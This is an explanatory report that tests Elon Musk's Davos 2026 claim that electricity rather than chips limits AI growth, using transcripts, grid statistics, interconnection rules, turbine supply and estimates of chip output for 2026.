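# Musk's Davos 2026 claim that electricity, not chips, will limit AI growth

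## What Musk said at Davos and how to measure it

On January 22, 2026, Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, that a shortage of electricity was holding back artificial intelligence. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, on tens of thousands of specialized chips. Musk expected manufacturers to produce more of these chips than companies outside China could power, possibly before the end of 2026. He proposed using solar power, first on the ground and then in orbit, where he expected running AI to be cheaper than anywhere on Earth by early 2029 at the latest.

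Musk ran Tesla, which makes electric cars, batteries and solar equipment, and SpaceX, which builds rockets and operates the Starlink satellite internet network. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, the Forum's own summary of the talk (Akram, 2026), also lists him as chief technology officer of xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. SpaceX acquired xAI eleven days after the talk. The interviewer, Larry Fink, heads the asset manager BlackRock and was the Forum's interim co-chair. Musk had for years called the meeting elitist and unaccountable, and a Reuters report in BusinessWorld describes his appearance as a last-minute debut. The 30-minute session also covered robots, ageing and Mars, and Musk forecast that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year.

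### The claims and their deadlines

The World Economic Forum published a transcript of the conversation. It contains ten claims about chips, energy and space that are specific enough to check. They are listed here in the order Musk made them.

| Claim | Timing in Musk's words | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power is the limiting factor for AI deployment | Present tense | January 2026 |
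| The world will produce more chips than it can turn on | "very soon, maybe even later this year" | Possibly 2026 |
| China is the exception: it can make 1,500 GW of solar panels a year and installs over 1,000 GW | Present tense | January 2026 |
| SpaceX will launch solar-powered AI satellites | "within a few years" | No fixed date |
| A square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could power the United States | None | None |
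| US tariffs make solar power artificially expensive | Present tense | January 2026 |
| SpaceX and Tesla will build up to 100 GW a year of solar manufacturing in the US | "about three years or something" | About January 2029 |
| SpaceX's Starship rocket will prove full reusability, cutting the cost of reaching space a hundredfold | "hopefully this year" | End of 2026 |
| A solar panel yields five times as much energy in space as on the ground | Present tense | None |
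| Space will be the cheapest place to put AI | "within two years, maybe three, three at the latest" | January 2028 to January 2029 |

Musk hedged some of these claims much more than others. "Maybe even later this year" allows the chip surplus to arrive in 2027 without making the prediction wrong, while "three at the latest" is a firm deadline. Confirming one claim also wouldn't confirm the others. Electricity could be the limit on AI in 2026 even if orbit turns out to be an expensive place to put AI.

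The record is unclear in a few places, most seriously in Musk's central argument, which contrasts exponential growth in chip production with slow growth in electricity. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk gives the rate for electricity as "10 percent, 4 percent a year, max", which makes no sense as it stands. In Rev's transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026), Musk breaks off mid-sentence, Fink supplies the number, "3%, 4% a year max", and Musk answers "Yeah." Rev's version is probably right, because the same "Yeah" follows the figure in the Forum's text, where Musk seems to be agreeing with himself. Business Today's *The lowest-cost place to run AI data centres will be in space* (2026) gives yet another rate, 4–5%.

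Neither man named a country. The lower range fits the United States better, because electricity generation there grew by 2.8% in 2025, according to a US Energy Information Administration note, *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026).

The two transcripts also differ on who said that China was building 100 GW of nuclear power. The Forum's version attributes the line to Musk, while Rev's attributes it to Fink, with Musk replying that solar was the bigger story. It is safer not to count the nuclear figure among Musk's claims.

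In the Forum's text, Musk says the SpaceX and Tesla teams are "both separately" working toward "100 gigawatts a year of solar power in the US", which could mean building solar farms. But Rev's text includes the phrase "of manufactured solar power", and Akram also writes of manufacturing capacity, so Musk almost certainly meant factories. It is unclear whether he meant 100 GW for each company or 100 GW between them.

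### Power, energy and capacity factor

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. It measures power, the rate at which a plant makes electricity or a building uses it. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. National statistics are usually given in units of energy. Peterson puts US generation in 2025 at 4,430 terawatt-hours (a terawatt is 1,000 GW). Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of about 506 GW, close to the 500 GW Musk quoted for average American use.

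Musk also spoke of gigawatts *a year*, which measures how fast generating capacity is built. If a factory makes 100 GW of panels a year, the panels it makes each year have a combined maximum output of 100 GW. They reach that maximum only in strong, direct sun and produce nothing at night.

Engineers use the capacity factor to compare a plant's average output with its maximum. IEEE's *Capacity factor* defines it as the energy a generating unit produces over a period, divided by the energy it would have produced at full rated output throughout. North American Clean Energy's *During the past year renewables battery storage added 61.3 GW* reproduces the official US figures for 2025 as 24.4% for large solar farms, 34.2% for wind, 48.7% for coal, 58.4% for natural gas and 91.0% for nuclear. Coal and gas plants have middling factors largely because their operators turn them down when demand is low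 or other power is cheaper. Solar farms have a low factor because their output depends on sunlight, so operators can't raise it at night.

Musk made this correction for China. He divided 1,000 GW of new panels a year by "four or five" and got about 250 GW of steady power, half of average American use. Dividing by five gives 200 GW, so he used the favourable end of the range. He said the panels would need batteries, because a steady load such as a data center also needs electricity at night.

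He made no such correction for the 100 GW of panels a year that Tesla and SpaceX hoped to make. At the American capacity factor, a year's output would supply about 24 GW on average. Meeting all US demand of 500 GW would therefore take about twenty years of production, not the five you get by dividing 500 by 100. The claim that panels yield five times as much in orbit also rests largely on capacity factor, since Musk's main reason was that in space "it's always sunny".

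### From chips to gigawatts

To compare chips produced with electricity available, both have to be in the same unit. Nvidia's GB300, one of the chips in SpaceX's data centers, has a rated power of 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from a chip research firm. But the chip needs a host processor, network cards and cooling, and with its share of those SemiAnalysis arrives at 2.12 kilowatts. For 200,000 chips, using 2.0 kilowatts as a round figure for the larger load:

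- chips alone: 200,000 × 1.4 kW = 280,000 kW, or 0.28 GW
- chips with supporting equipment: 200,000 × 2.0 kW = 400,000 kW, or 0.40 GW

Using the exact 2.12 kilowatts would raise the second result to 0.42 GW. An order of this size is realistic. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filings listed at least 220,000 GB300s beyond the 110,000 already in its current plans. A 0.40 GW load running all year uses about 3.5 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of US generation. Supplying it from solar farms alone would take about 1.6 GW of panels, plus batteries.

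The range from 0.28 to 0.40 GW is wide enough to make companies' capacity announcements hard to compare, because they do not all count the same things. SpaceX reports "nameplate compute", its own measure, which multiplies the number of installed chips by their full power draw and leaves out cooling and other site load. On its August 2026 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 GW at the end of June. The sites need more power than that. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. At a ratio of 1.2, each watt of computing needs another 0.2 watts for everything else.

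Growth rates alone cannot settle Musk's argument, because the American system is so large that even a small percentage increase adds a lot of power. The 2.8% increase in 2025 was small beside the exponential growth in chips, but by the same conversion it came to roughly 14 GW of extra average power. That would run about 6.5 million GB300s with their supporting equipment. Data centers do not get all the new electricity, however, and a rise in national output does not help a site without a line to carry it.

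### What makes power the limit

Musk used "limiting factor" to mean what economists call a binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace of growth. Until that shortage eases, more of any other input does not help. Suppose a company has enough chips to use 1 GW, but its site can power and cool only 0.7 GW of them. More chips would add nothing, while another 0.1 GW of power would put 0.1 GW of idle chips to work. Once the site passes 1 GW, only more chips will help.

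Electricity can limit AI growth even if it is a small part of the cost of running a chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a very large buyer about $2.31 an hour to own and run. If electricity cost ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for that chip and its equipment would come to about 21 cents an hour, a tenth of the total or a little less. A company with chips idle for lack of power could therefore pay several times the normal price for electricity and still be better off than leaving them unused. For this reason, data-center owners who are short of power tend to look for faster, more expensive sources before they stop building.

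Buyers' ability to plan ahead complicates the test of Musk's prediction. If power is short, unused chips may pile up in warehouses, as he expected. But buyers who see the shortage coming can order fewer chips or send them to places with spare electricity. Power would then be the limit even without a large stock of unused chips.

The constraint varies by place, as Musk's exception for China implies. On the day of the talk, Fortune reported that two large data centers in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia is based, might stand empty for years until they get electricity. Power was the limit for their owners, regardless of the national totals.

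In January, Musk named only power as the limit on AI growth. By June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, listed three physical constraints on that growth: chip manufacturing, data center infrastructure and power generation. The company was by then planning a chip factory with Tesla, called Terafab, partly to protect itself from future chip shortages.

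Two companies can face different limits in the same month. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that on the August call Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling online by the end of 2027, or close to 15 GW allowing for delays. He told investors on the SpaceX call to expect computing capacity closer to 10 GW than to 5 by the same date. Even if each gigawatt of chips needed another half a gigawatt for servers and cooling, 10 GW of chips would use 15 GW. If SpaceX met its 20 GW target, it would therefore have spare power and be waiting for Nvidia to deliver chips. These are ambitions from a company that had 1.4 GW running at the time, but they would put SpaceX in the opposite position to the empty buildings in Santa Clara.

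### What Musk's companies stood to gain

Tesla sells solar equipment and the Megapack, a battery in a shipping container that stores power for grids and large sites. If electricity is scarce and solar is the remedy, demand for both products rises. Some of that demand comes from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX lists a gigawatt-scale Megapack installation among its achievements for 2026.

A shortage of power hurt xAI but also gave it an opportunity, because it had built data centers unusually fast and a powered site is worth more when rivals cannot get one. After the merger, SpaceX began renting out some of this capacity. Such agreements added $1.6 billion to its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the SpaceX call.

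SpaceX had the most at stake in the claims about orbit. Data centers in space would need launches on a scale that no existing customer requires, and SpaceX would sell the launches, build the satellites and carry the data over Starlink. Its prospectus repeats much of the Davos argument, including the 99.8% figure that Musk gave for the Sun's share of the solar system's mass, which SpaceX applies to energy. The prospectus also changes the date for the AI satellites from "within a few years" to "as early as 2028", and by August Musk was telling investors 2027. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reports that the shares began trading on June 12, less than five months after Davos. The sale raised about $85.7 billion. In 2025, the AI business had brought in $3.2 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue and made an operating loss of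 $6.4 billion.

Musk's complaint about tariffs fits this pattern less well. Cheaper imported panels would help any company trying to power data centers, including his own. But tariffs also protect American panel factories from Chinese competition, and Musk said in answer to Fink's next question that Tesla and SpaceX intended to build such factories. The complaint also put Musk at odds with President Trump, who had criticised clean energy and frozen approvals for major wind and solar projects on land.

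## Why American data centers struggle to get electricity

Musk's figure for growth in electricity, 3 or 4 percent a year at most, was slightly too high for the United States. It is also weak evidence of a shortage. Power plants generate only what customers are using at that moment, so national output can grow slowly either because customers want little more or because nobody can supply more. A better measure is how long a developer with money and a finished design has to wait for power.

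### What the US grid added in 2025 and 2026

In November, the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put total US electricity generation at 4,309 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 4,425 in 2025, an increase of 2.7%. It forecast a further 2.6% increase in 2026, to 4,539 terawatt-hours. The extra 114 terawatt-hours equal 13 GW of average power. The agency expects growth of only 1.2% in 2027, partly because it forecasts a milder summer, which does not affect whether a utility can connect a data center.

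Power companies have built new plants faster than those percentages suggest. According to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), they added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026. But most of the new capacity is solar farms and batteries, so average output will be much lower than that capacity. The official capacity factors for 2025 allow a rough estimate of the average output from the 2026 plan.

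| Type | Planned for 2026 | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 24.4% | 10.6 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | – | none |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 34.2% | 4.0 GW |
| Natural gas | 6.3 GW | 58.4% | 3.7 GW |

The 86 GW of new capacity therefore amounts to about 18 GW of average power, before subtracting the old plants that close. The gas figure slightly understates what gas plants could supply, since they could run for more hours if demand were higher. Batteries don't generate power, but they can store midday solar power for the evening, when supplies are often tightest.

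New generating capacity also falls short of plans. In August 2025, EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025) put expected additions for that year at 64 GW, but companies built 11 GW less. By November 2026, the EIA outlook implied about 31 GW of new solar for the year instead of the planned 43.4 GW. Battery additions stayed closer to plan. EIA (2026) counted 8.3 GW added in the first half of the year, with another 14 GW due in the second.

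In the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk calls the rate at which electricity supply was growing "negligible". That is hard to reconcile with the largest expansion in over twenty years, but easier to defend if the growth is compared with data center demand.

### How much data centers want

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated how much electricity American data centers use in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center. They counted the servers and AI chips that manufacturers had shipped or expected to ship, and multiplied by the power each one draws. By this method, data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, with a range of 521 to 843. To reach the central estimate, data centers' consumption would have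 to grow by an average of 76 terawatt-hours a year, which is two-thirds of the increase in total US generation in 2026.

Data centers also need grid connections larger than their average use. The 649 terawatt-hours come to an average of 74 GW. But a data center typically uses about half of the connection it reserves, because it keeps backup capacity and leaves room for maintenance. Smith and colleagues therefore expect data centers to need 148 GW of connections by 2030.

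Their model leaves out grid shortages, so it effectively assumes that every chip can be powered. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, did allow for shortages. In April 2026 it projected that data centers worldwide would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That was close to its projection of a year earlier, although investment had boomed in between. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, attributes this to bottlenecks both in electricity (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines) and in chip supply (memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins them to processors).

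Even data centers' current electricity use is uncertain. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* reports that another IEA review attributed about 7% of US demand to data centers, along with about half of the growth in that demand in 2025. The article also reports that data-center use grew by 17% that year. Growth at that rate could not raise their share of the total from 4.7% to 7% in one year, so the IEA and Berkeley Lab are presumably counting different things.

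### From application to switch-on

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. The utility or regional grid operator adds the new load to a computer model of the network and checks for problems such as overheated lines, low voltage, or too little generation on the hottest afternoon of the year. If it finds one, someone has to pay for upgrades, and the utility has to build them before the site can draw its full load.

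In Texas, interconnection studies became a bottleneck. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, used to study large loads one at a time. The law firm Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections* reports that ERCOT designed its rules for 40 to 50 large loads at a time and then received 225 new requests in a year. Every large project changes the results for nearby projects, so when one developer drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the rest.

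By mid-2026, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 438 GW, nearly 90% of it for data centers, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). ERCOT's customers have never used more than 85.5 GW at once. Much of the 438 GW is for projects that will never be built. Companies could join the queue by filling in an information form, and ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* describes speculators who did so without doing the work needed to finance a data center or get it approved. Real projects still have to wait behind these speculative requests.

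Serious applicants also cause delays. Developers must submit a technical model of how their site will behave on the grid, and ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit* (2026) reports that about 18% of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable at first. A site's behavior on the grid matters more for AI than for most industries because thousands of chips often work in step. The IEA notes that an AI data center's server load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

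After the study, a large site usually still needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming line. It may also need new transmission lines, which require permission from landowners and regulators. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, mentions transmission lines that need approval from 1,700 landowners. If the region doesn't have enough generation at peak times, it will also need new power plants, which have their own connection queue. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's 2026 report, gives some current lead times, and Epoch AI gave others in December 2025.

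| Item | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Small gas turbines, order to operation | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Large combined-cycle gas turbines, order to operation | 36–48 months | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection for a new solar farm | 5–7 years | Epoch AI |

The five-year figure for turbines is longer than either of Epoch AI's figures, probably because manufacturers' backlogs have been growing. Developers can do some of these steps at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the separate waits. But a developer who orders transformers before the study is finished has to guess what it will require.

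Finally, the developer needs permission to switch the data center on. Two data centers in Santa Clara have been built but might stand empty for years because they have no electricity. Fortune attributes the wider problem to decades of underinvestment in an aging grid.

In Texas, the obstacle became political on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data-center connections until officials had answers about the projects' use of energy, water and public money, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency sites to switch on, while other large users could still connect. It intends to finish auditing about 300 proposals by December 10. For sites that already had their lines and transformers, the pause caused the delay, rather than a physical shortage. Growth in the region continued because existing sites could keep adding load. In September,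 the Arizona Daily Star reported that the EIA still expected the group of states that includes Texas to lead the country in growth of electricity sales.

### New rules for large loads

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, according to the utility accountant Russ Hissom. One was PJM, the country's largest, whose territory runs from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM has forecast that peak demand will rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. AES Ohio, a utility in the region, expects enough new load by 2032 to nearly triple its peak.

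FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) stated that PJM's rules appeared unjust or unreasonable because they lacked proper terms for large loads. The commission suggested defining these loads as single sites of 50 megawatts or more. It gave PJM 60 days to defend the rules or explain how to fix them. PJM's answer had to cover how large customers apply, how engineers study them, who pays for upgrades, and what service PJM could offer customers willing to limit their electricity use. PJM also had 30 days to report how it would find enough generation.

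There will be no single national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that setting rules for one grid operator at a time has worked before and gives opponents less to sue over. The orders were unlikely to shorten many waits in 2026 because FERC wanted to leave existing deals alone and asked for a transition period before any new terms apply. A separate change may help sooner. The Troutman Energy Report recorded that on June 9 FERC accepted a faster PJM track for a limited number of new power plants.

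Some developers have tried to skip the queue by building beside an existing power plant and taking its output directly, which leaves less power for everyone else who relied on the plant. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that under an earlier FERC order, the plant's owner must pay for the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable and cannot withdraw the plant's capacity until they are all in service.

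FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies entirely within Texas. Under a June 2025 state law, users of 75 megawatts or more must disclose information and reduce their use when required, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The state's utility commission also approved a plan to study qualified large projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. ERCOT (2026) announced the plan on the same day as the federal orders. Abbott's audit then interrupted the plan before developers had learned whether their projects were in the group.

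### Ways around the grid

Developers who don't want to wait can generate power on site, and most choose natural gas. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects in the pipeline for US data centers. The IEA tracked these projects by satellite and found that about a fifth had started clearing land or building. *The IEA Weighs in* gives a larger total for on-site power, 70 GW, with only 5.6 GW under construction.

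Leaving the grid also means giving up its spare capacity. If one of a grid's hundreds of power plants breaks down, the others can replace its output. An isolated site has to keep its own reserve for breakdowns, maintenance and sudden swings in load. The IEA estimates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas turbines, which are currently hard to get. The agency doubts that on-site power is necessarily faster for data centers at scale. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States.

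In a gas turbine, burning fuel heats compressed air, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that spin a shaft. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for another turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. Developers in a hurry often buy small turbines derived from jet engines instead. Epoch AI found some that cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants.

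Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have about 85% of the market. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that GE Vernova's backlog extended into 2028, and that AI accounted for 65% of Siemens Energy's most recent orders. GE Vernova planned to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW a year by 2028. Siemens Energy planned to increase its output from 22 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028, and Mitsubishi planned to double its output in two years.

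Gas turbine makers can't raise output quickly because the blades, and the fixed vanes that steer gas onto them, are hard to make. In the hottest part of a modern turbine, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal. Foundries cast these parts from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. They pour the alloy around a fragile ceramic core and draw the mould slowly out of the furnace so that one crystal grows through the whole part. Then they dissolve the core to leave channels for cooling air, and add a heat-resistant coating. A small flaw can mean scrapping the part. Few foundries can meet the required standard, and they supply jet-engine makers too, so a turbine company can't double its output just by adding assembly lines. Manufacturers are also wary of overbuilding. *The IEA Weighs in* projects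 modest expansion at existing factories and few new ones.

Fuel cells don't need turbine blades because they turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Factories build them as small units that developers can install in rows. They still need a gas supply, and a gigawatt site needs a great many units.

Batteries can absorb the rapid swings in load at data centers that have their own turbines. At data centers connected to the grid, they can carry part of the load for a few hours when the grid is short of power. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

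Agreements to cut use at peak hours could free up more power than any of these. Utilities size the grid for a few extreme days, so it has power to spare for most of the year. Epoch AI cites a study which found that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new load if data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25%. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours and would average about a quarter of full power in those hours. With yearly cuts of 1%, the grid could take on 126 GW. Google has made such agreements in Indiana and Tennessee. But technology companies objected to a PJM proposal that could have made cuts compulsory, and Epoch AI warns that nobody knows how well such cuts would work at close to 100 GW. They also don't help where the local line is too small all year.

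### Whether money can shorten the wait

Five weeks before Davos, Epoch AI argued that people were exaggerating America's power problem. US electricity supply hardly grew for decades, but real prices barely moved over the last twenty years. If customers had wanted more power than the industry could build, prices should have risen. On this reading, output was flat because demand was flat, and the country has many easy options for adding supply that it never needed to use.

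Epoch AI assumes that AI will need 100 GW in the United States by 2030, above the 30 to 80 GW it thinks likely, and adds up the possible sources. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines by then. Solar installation at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, which Epoch AI counts as only 40 GW because data centers run day and night. Flexible demand could add 76 GW or more. AI companies would get only some of this capacity, but they would not need all of it.

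The argument depends most on cost. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a leading data center cost roughly ten times as much as the power, and SemiAnalysis' figures for the GB300 give much the same ratio. Those figures are 2.12 kilowatts and $2.31 an hour for each chip. At those rates, a site that draws 1 GW all year, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, would run about 470,000 chips and cost about $9.5 billion a year. In the table, this total is assumed to include electricity at a normal price of ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

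| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Power at 10 cents | Power at 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Chips and everything else | $8.7 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Total | $9.5 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Electricity's share | 9% | 23% |

Tripling the price of electricity would raise the data center's total cost of $8.7 billion a year by only 18%. If the chips arrive before the power does, the owner still bears most of that cost but has nothing to sell. Paying triple for electricity for five years would cost about as much as leaving the site without power for one. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will delay data centers by months, not years.

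The arithmetic is good evidence of what developers will pay for turbines, but weaker evidence of how many they can buy. A company that outbids a utility for a turbine gets power sooner by delaying the utility's supply. Total supply grows only when the foundries and factories expand. The 200 GW of turbines is a worldwide figure, and the United States provides about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If each company's turbines are distributed in proportion to its revenue, which is a crude assumption, the country would get roughly 70 GW from the two companies between 2026 and 2030, for all uses. With the IEA's allowance for reserves, 70 GW of on-site turbines would reliably run 41 to 54 GW of data centers.

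In some queues, companies can't pay to get electricity sooner. Money may persuade a landowner, but it couldn't lift the Texas pause. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin attributes the shortage mostly to local bottlenecks, which appear when large data centers are built faster than grid upgrades and approvals are completed. That explanation fits the evidence better than Musk's national growth rate does, and it also limits where Epoch AI's conclusion applies. A delay of months is plausible for a company that can still choose its site and fuel, but much less so for the owner of a finished building in Santa Clara.

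## Whether chips outran electricity in 2026

Musk's prediction depends on whether factories deliver more chips than the available power can run. Long waits for grid connections do not prove the prediction, because chips could be even harder to get. The empty buildings in Santa Clara show that two owners lack electricity, but the chips that might have gone there may be running somewhere else.

### Two earlier warnings

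Musk had made much the same forecast two years earlier. In early 2024, he spoke by video to Bosch Connected World, a technology conference in Berlin, and said that the chip shortage would be followed by shortages of transformers and then electricity. He expected that by 2025 companies would be unable to find enough electricity to run all their chips.

Late in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that the company's biggest problem was power, not the supply of chips, and that it could have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. This seemed to support Musk's claim. Specifically, Nadella complained of a lack of "warm shells", finished buildings with power and cooling already connected. A company can run short of those because either the utility or the builders are late. Nadella did not say how many chips Microsoft couldn't plug in.

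Other evidence from 2025 fits Musk's forecast less well. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the data centers that OpenAI rents grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW that year. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware. By late 2025 it took weeks. A general shortage of electricity should have made that delay longer.

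### The year's chips in gigawatts

Chip makers don't report their output in gigawatts, but Epoch AI has estimated it from sales data. All the AI chips sold by the five largest makers up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand. The chips alone have a combined rated power of 12 GW, which Epoch AI multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

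Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Power use grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI tripled its power use in 2025 while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, which suggests that capacity per watt improves by about a third a year.

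- growth in the power of all chips sold, during 2025: 3 ÷ 1.33 = 2.25 times
- chips sold in 2025: 12 GW − (12 GW ÷ 2.25) = 6.7 GW
- growth in yearly sales, 2025 to 2026: 2.5 ÷ 1.33 = 1.88 times
- chips sold in 2026: 6.7 GW × 1.88 = about 12.5 GW

The power their sites need depends heavily on the multiplier used to convert chip power to total site power. SemiAnalysis' figures for the GB300 imply a multiplier of about 1.5, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts it at roughly 2. The sales estimates are also uncertain, with most of Epoch AI's ranges extending by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The last column applies that margin to the whole year.

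| Multiplier | Basis | Site power for 2026's chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | SemiAnalysis, GB300 | 19 GW | 13–28 GW |
| 2.0 | Epoch AI, sales database | 25 GW | 17–38 GW |
| 2.5 | Epoch AI, 30 GW estimate | 31 GW | 21–47 GW |

The middle row, 25 GW, is a reasonable working figure. Excluding China, as Musk did, lowers it slightly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that only about 10% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, so his prediction would apply to about 22 of the 25 GW.

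Nvidia's revenue offers a rough check. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity per dollar improves by about 30% a year, nearly the same rate as capacity per watt. The price of chips per watt should therefore change little, and a 110% rise in revenue should mean about 2.1 times as many gigawatts, a little above the 1.88 used here. Expensive memory may explain some of the difference, since it raises the price of a chip without raising its power draw.

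### How much power arrived

There is no complete count of the power that came online for these chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database built from satellite images and permits, which covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which means it has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At least the largest builders, then, were adding power about as fast as chip output grew. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May had OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each reaching 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. The companies had about 1.9 and 1.4 GW, respectively, at the end of 2025, so those two alone would add 7 to 9 GW.

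The best available substitute worldwide is the IEA's projection that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. If use grew by the same amount each year, data centers would draw an average of 10.6 GW more in 2026 than in 2025. If it grew by the same percentage each year, the increase would be 8 GW.

Those are averages, and the 25 GW of chips is a maximum. It also includes chips sold too late in the year to be installed by December. The chips that needed power during 2026 come to about 21 GW if installation takes one quarter, or 18 GW if it takes two. How much of that power the sites actually draw has to be assumed. As one guide, Berkeley Lab found that data centers typically use about half of the connection capacity they reserve, but AI sites may well use more.

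| | Average power in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth in data-center use, from the IEA's projection | 8–11 GW |
| New chips, if sites average 50% of maximum draw | 9–11 GW |
| New chips, if sites average 70% of maximum draw | 13–15 GW |

At 50%, the chips would need almost exactly as much power as they got, and at 70% they would need 2 to 7 GW more. American figures give a similar result. About 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States, so at 50% the new chips there would use about 7 GW. The Energy Information Administration's forecast implies 13 GW of extra average power for all customers in 2026. If data centers took half of that, the share the IEA found for 2025, they got 6.5 GW.

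The data are too uncertain to support such close agreement. The IEA's projection includes ordinary data centers as well as AI, and estimates of the starting point differ. Our World in Data, a research site that compiles statistics, lists the IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 alongside another estimate of 788, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The arithmetic makes it unlikely that chips outran power by a factor of two, but it could easily miss a surplus of millions of chips, which would need several gigawatts.

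### The shortage of silicon

A week before Davos, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, described the opposite problem. It manufactures chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. On January 15, an analyst asked its chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether TSMC considered the electricity supply when planning new factories. Wei replied that he had asked the cloud companies about it, according to the transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said they had started working on power five or six years earlier and now told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". TSMC had also looked into turbines, nuclear plants, server racks and cooling systems, which Wei judged "so far, so good".

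Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, took this as an admission that chips, not power, were in short supply. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because Wei was passing on what one customer had told him. But TSMC was also acting on it, raising its planned investment from $40.9 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. Wei said spending that much would be a disaster for TSMC if the demand turned out not to be real. He called capacity "very tight" and expected to spend 2026 and 2027 trying to close the gap.

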